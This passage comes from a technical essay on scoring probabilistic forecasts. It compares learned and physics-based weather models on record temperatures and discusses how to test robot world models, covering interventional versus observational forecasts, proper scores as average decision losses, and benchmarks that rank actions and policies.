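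London's record-breaking temperature on 19 July 2022 was higher than any member of the IFS ensemble had forecast 36 or 12 hours earlier. The learned models, particularly WeatherGen, did assign substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

The reliability of this result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, an estimate of the weather at each moment. It contains 795,818 record-breaking values for 2022, counting each place and time separately. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage on records, and IFS had the better Brier score at three days. The two learned models had been trained on the operational analysis, and a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern.

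Weather stations are a third reference, and neither learned model had trained on them directly. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The learned models' advantage is therefore real but probably smaller than the table suggests. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS.

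Single-forecast models may also contain more information about extremes than their muted values suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events (2026)* applies a threshold-weighted potential CRPS to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Zhang's warning still applies to anyone who reads GraphCast's raw temperature as a plain forecast, because they would be misled about a coming record.

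These results do not show how learned models handle other extremes. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, which is unusually smooth in space and time, and only one year. Hurricanes and extreme rain provide far fewer cases to test on. The study also does not rule out that the models would struggle with heat far beyond anything in their training data. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, caution that tests covering a year or a few years are short compared with the timescales on which the atmosphere varies.

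### Why weather is easier to score than video

Weather forecasters agree on which quantities to predict, such as the temperature two metres above the ground at a given place at noon, and a weather model outputs them directly. With a generated video, someone has to choose which outcomes to score and then measure them from the frames.

A weather model that runs four times a day makes 1,460 forecasts a year, and forecasters can soon check each one against the actual weather. But most prompts for a video generator describe a scene that nobody will ever film, so there is no real outcome to score the video against.

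Long archives are especially useful for rare events. Wessel and colleagues needed 39 years of data to define a record. ERA5's successor will cover more than 75 years, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). Past forecasts are also available in a shared archive, described in Snell's *TIGGE at 20* (2026), which has collected ensembles from the world's weather centres for two decades. People who test video generators have no comparable archive of the same scene, observed thousands of times, from which to learn how often the ball goes right.

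## Actions and decisions

A robot or a self-driving car can use a world model to compare actions by predicting what each one would lead to. A good score on recorded data doesn't show that a model can do this, because the recordings contain only the actions that somebody chose.

### Predicting the effect of an action

Suppose an operator wants balls to go left at a fork, where 70% would go left without intervention. The operator has a better view than the camera and taps every ball that is drifting right, which redirects half of them. In the recordings, 100% of the untapped balls and 50% of the tapped balls go left.

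A model that learns from these recordings will forecast left with a probability of 100% without a tap and 50% with one. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and no forecaster with the same camera could get a better expected Brier score. But a robot that used the model to decide whether to tap would avoid tapping, because the forecasts make it look harmful. If a tap has no effect on balls already heading left, tapping every ball would raise the share going left from 70% to 85%.

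The model's forecast is *observational*. It gives the probability of left among the balls the operator tapped, $P(\text{left} \mid \text{tap}) = 0.5$. The robot needs an *interventional* forecast, the probability of left if someone taps the ball regardless of what it is doing, $P(\text{left} \mid do(\text{tap})) = 0.85$. The two forecasts agree if the operator chooses balls at random, or if the model's input includes everything that guided the operator's choice.

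Even when actions are chosen at random, a model can score well overall while badly forecasting the effect of an action that people rarely tried. Suppose the operator picks one ball in 100 at random and hits it hard to the right, after which only 5% go left. A model that always forecasts a 70% chance of left, regardless of the hit, has an expected Brier score of 0.213 over all the balls, compared with 0.208 for a model that forecasts the correct probability in both cases. On the balls that were hit, the scores are 0.47 and 0.05. The first model would not help a robot get the ball to the right, although its overall score is only 2% worse.

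In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider the extreme case in which a dataset contains only one action for each situation. They prove that any model that uses the action then has a counterpart that ignores it and fits the data equally well. A trained network may still learn something about actions from similar situations, so the researchers also ran a test.

One study altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, for example by making the gripper let go too early. Running the altered sequences in the simulator showed which ones failed. Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and how well a task will go, then rated each sequence from the point of the change. On one group of tasks, it gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 failures but only 70% of the 1,196 successes.

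A common summary of such results is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and Cosmos Policy scored 0.497. After further training on altered sequences with known outcomes, it scored 0.743.

A model can also give high values to fewer failures without getting any better at distinguishing them from successes. On another group of tasks, Cosmos Policy gave high values to under 3% of the failures, but also to hardly any of the successes. Better predictions did not raise the robot's success rate in the simulator, where it completed about 97% of its tasks whether or not the training included the altered sequences.

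*MiraBench* (2026) tested 12 configurations of robot world models and found a widespread tendency to predict success for failing actions. It also found that the visual quality of a model's videos was a poor guide to whether the videos followed the actions.

### The ladder from L0 to L7

Yu and colleagues argue that a model meant for decisions should be judged by whether it predicts the effects of actions, ranks policies correctly and improves planning. (A policy is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot's control network.) In their survey of the literature, they often found a mismatch between claims and evidence, such as using video quality to support a claim that a model can evaluate policies. They sort the evidence into eight levels:

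| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look real? | FVD, human preference |
| L1 | Does it match the recorded future? | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Model judges, caption comparisons |
| L3 | Does it obey physics? | Checks on contact, depth and whether objects persist |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the result correctly? | Different actions from the same starting point |
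| L5 | Does the model predict success or reward? | Reward accuracy, calibration of success probabilities |
| L6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real success rates |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Real performance after planning or training with the model |

Yu and colleagues regard L4 as the first truly interventional test, and L5 to L7 as the most direct evidence that a model is useful for decisions. A model doesn't have to pass the levels in order. For example, one that predicts compressed representations may plan well without producing any video.

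A CRPS computed from recorded futures would belong with the L1 evidence. Yu and colleagues find that measuring distance to the recording, as that evidence does, penalises other plausible futures. A CRPS would fix that fault, but it would still test only the actions in the recordings.

Calibration has no level of its own. It appears at L5, for predicted success probabilities, and again among the measures for L6. It also matters in a stress test that Yu and colleagues recommend, in which developers search for the policy $\hat\pi$ that does best inside the model and then run it in the real environment. The exploitability gap is

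$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat J$ is the performance predicted by the model and $J$ is the real performance. A large gap means that the search has found a weakness in the model instead of a good policy.

Using too few rollouts can cause some of this gap. Suppose a robot compares 100 actions that each succeed half the time, using ten rollouts of a perfect model for each. There is a 66% chance that at least one action will succeed in nine or ten of its rollouts. The robot would then estimate that action's success rate at 90% or more, although the true rate is 50%.

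A model can make such searches safer by indicating which of its estimates are unreliable. Yu and colleagues want the model's stated uncertainty to be calibrated, so that a known share (say 95%) of the policies with low uncertainty perform within a chosen distance of the prediction. Like the confidence maps of C3, calibrated uncertainty shows only how far to trust an estimate.

For anyone who wants a single number, Yu and colleagues suggest pass-or-fail gates at L4, L5 and L6, so that high visual quality can't make up for wrong predictions about the effects of actions. They accept that lower-level metrics may predict usefulness in some fields, and that full interventional tests are often impractical on real robots because someone has to restore the same starting state each time. They also accept that an engineer choosing between two complete systems may need only the final success rates. Those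 rates also depend on the planner and the reward model, so they don't show how much the world model contributed.

### Proper scores as average losses

Decision theory offers a partial reply to Yu and colleagues, because by Schervish's theorem a proper score for a yes-or-no event is already an average loss over many decisions. Suppose a robot has to reach across the right exit of the fork. If the ball arrives while the arm is there, the damage costs $L$. Waiting until the ball has passed costs $C$ and avoids the damage. If the chance of right is $r$, reaching costs $rL$ on average, so the robot should wait whenever

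$$r > \frac{C}{L}.$$

With damage of 10 and a waiting cost of 2, the threshold is 20%. The true chance of right is 30%, so the robot should wait. A robot using the "always left" model sees no risk, reaches every time and loses 3 on average instead of 2. The table shows what happens with other waiting costs:

| Waiting cost | Threshold | Correct model (30% right) | Always left (0% right) | Half and half (50% right) |
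|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | waits, loses 2 | reaches, loses 3 | waits, loses 2 |
| 4 | 40% | reaches, loses 3 | reaches, loses 3 | waits, loses 4 |
| 6 | 60% | reaches, loses 3 | reaches, loses 3 | reaches, loses 3 |

A wrong probability does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The robot with a threshold of 20% would act the same way under the correct model and the half-and-half one, so it has no reason to prefer the correct model. The same is true of the correct model and "always left" for the robot with a threshold of 40%.

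To get from these separate problems to a score, set the damage to 1 and write $\theta$ for the waiting cost, which is then also the threshold. Compare the robot's loss with that of a robot that knew where the ball would go. Waiting for a ball that goes left wastes $\theta$. Reaching when the ball goes right costs 1 instead of $\theta$, an avoidable loss of $1-\theta$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a forecast of $r$ has an avoidable loss of

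$$\int_0^r \theta\,d\theta = \frac{r^2}{2} \ \text{ if the ball goes left,} \qquad \int_r^1 (1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2} \ \text{ if it goes right.}$$

This is half the Brier score, so the three models' expected Brier scores of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30 are twice their average avoidable losses over all such robots. Weighting the thresholds by $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ instead of equally gives the logarithmic score.

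The dispute is therefore partly about which decisions to count. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as waiting, a robot should wait whenever the probability of hitting someone is above 1%. The Brier score gives only a twentieth of its weight to decision thresholds below 5%, so a model could have a very good Brier score and still be dangerous for that robot to use.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) recommends looking at each threshold separately with a Murphy diagram, which plots twice the average avoidable loss against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every strictly proper score. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on how the score weights the thresholds, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found for two sets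 of solar flare forecasts.

Loveday and his co-authors at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared official thunderstorm forecasts with the automated ones that meteorologists start from. Over tropical seas one day ahead, the official forecasts matched or beat the automated ones at most probability thresholds but did worse between 22% and 29%, a difference that a single average score would not have shown. The meteorologists often capped their forecasts just below 30% to agree with a separate warning product. Because the automated forecasts were too high, the cap helped people who act only at 30% or more, but it hurt people with slightly lower thresholds.

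This reply is limited in an important way because its derivation assumes that the robot's choice doesn't affect the ball. A similar assumption is reasonable for someone deciding whether to cancel a fireworks display because of a storm. But a robot that can tap the ball needs a separate forecast for each action, and a score on recorded futures may not test those forecasts well. A proper score still works if the tester sets the action and then observes the outcome, so Yu and colleagues' objection is stronger against the usual data than against the scores.

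### Rerunning saved games

In a computer game, a tester can change one thing and see what happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Language models read a report on the game at turn 60, with tables, histories and maps, and answer forecasting questions about turns 90 to 270. The game then continues under computer players to determine the correct answers.

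The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of forecast:

- An unconditional forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a civilization having more than 25 cities at turn 240.
- An observational conditional forecast gives the chance of that event among games in which something else also happened, such as the civilization becoming a republic. Lee and colleagues describe how to score these from a large collection of games, but had not yet released this part.
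- An interventional forecast gives the chance of the event if somebody makes the civilization a republic at turn 60. To score it, they edit the saved game and run it again.

The main unconditional test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions, scored with the Brier score, and 2,310 numerical questions, scored with CRPS. About 30 models took part, and Lee and colleagues reported detailed results for nine. GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score of the nine, 0.220, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, 0.313. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The average of the nine was 0.205 at turn 90 and 0.264 at turn 270, so the models had some skill at short range but not at long range. They made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, which suggests they could read the reports.

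For the interventional test, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilization to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They then checked whether telling a model about the change brought its forecast closer to what happened in the edited game. It did for all nine models, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

These gains are encouraging but small, and a model may achieve some of them with little understanding of causes. For example, adding 500 gold directly raises a civilization's treasury, which is one of the quantities in the benchmark's questions. A control experiment with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. Adding a meaningless condition to the question hardly changed the model's Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without a condition), but adding the real condition, a switch to a republic, raised it to 0.360. The model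 therefore responded to the content of the condition, but these scores don't show that it responded well.

Like a recording, each edited game also provides only one outcome. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same game many times with different random seeds, which would give a reference distribution for each action. They describe the current interventional tests as demonstrations.

A related benchmark, *CivWorldBench* (2026), tested whether a language model's advice helped an agent play. Advice from the models Opus and Sol led to larger estimated gains than advice from Kimi, although Kimi was better at forecasting from associations. Opus and Sol were the best at inferring hidden facts and at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. In one game, the agent had treated a conditional chance of losing its cities as a certainty, and Opus's correction saved two of them. With so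 few advisers, the comparison is only weak evidence for Yu and colleagues' position.

### Ranking actions and policies

For some decisions, a robot needs to know only which action is best. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated videos could be used to rank action sequences correctly. The test used 500 recorded sequences from a LIBERO group in which a robot arm moves objects. In the simulator, 284 had succeeded and 216 had failed. Each world model generated 12 seconds of video from the starting images and recorded actions. A separate network then scored how likely each video was to show success.

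The original world model had an AUROC of 0.712, so it ranked a failure above a success in 29% of pairs. Ctrl-World, an earlier model, had an AUROC of 0.610. Liu and colleagues then trained the original model further, using a second network that learned to distinguish the model's generated sequences from recorded ones with the same actions. The resulting model, GroundedDream, reached 0.849. On a group of longer tasks, the same training raised the AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.665.

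Another training method, Self Forcing, roughly halved the original model's FID, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.699. As in *MiraBench*, better-looking video did not come with better predictions about actions.

AUROC doesn't require calibrated probabilities because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked. If one action succeeds 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that estimates 90% and 80% still ranks the better action higher.

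Loveday and colleagues used simulated forecasts to show that one set of forecasts can rank cases better than another and still get a worse Brier score. They drew true probabilities between 0 and 50%, then halved them, doubled them or added random noise. The halved and doubled forecasts rank cases exactly as well as the true probabilities, and the noisy ones rank them worse. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.100 for the true probabilities, 0.106 for the halved ones, 0.108 for the noisy ones and 0.125 for the doubled ones. A robot that only has to pick the best action should therefore prefer the doubled forecasts to the noisy ones, even though the doubled ones score worse.

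Ranking fails if the errors differ between actions. A model that overestimates the success of risky grasps more than that of safer ones may rank the risky grasps higher. Mode collapse is also a problem because a generator that always shows the most likely outcome gives a 100% success rate both to an action that succeeds 95% of the time and to one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Robotics researchers also use video models to rank whole policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a policy in generated video and on real robots. The video model ranked them accurately, although its estimated success rates were too low. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. In that test the model received each policy's recorded actions, so the policies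 never had to react to generated images, which may contain errors.

Liu and colleagues let policies react to the generated images and found that both the original model and Ctrl-World overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. One policy turned on a stove in 42% of simulator trials, while the original model estimated 58% and GroundedDream 50%. When they moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the world models' training, a policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 68% to 0%. The original model predicted a fall from 60% to 36%, and GroundedDream from 64% to 4%.

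The final test was on a real robot, where each policy made 200 attempts at four tasks. The initial policy succeeded in 31% of its attempts. Training it inside the original world model raised this to 39%, and training it inside GroundedDream raised it to 51%. This is L7 evidence, and it agrees with the ranking results.

A correct ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to use. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two world models on eight policies with simulator success rates from 29% to 85%. The PrimeSim model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points in its estimated success rates. The other model, a version of Wan 2.2, had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. An engineer who relied on Wan's estimates and required a success rate of 75% would have rejected the policy that achieved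 85%, because Wan's estimate for it was about 67%.
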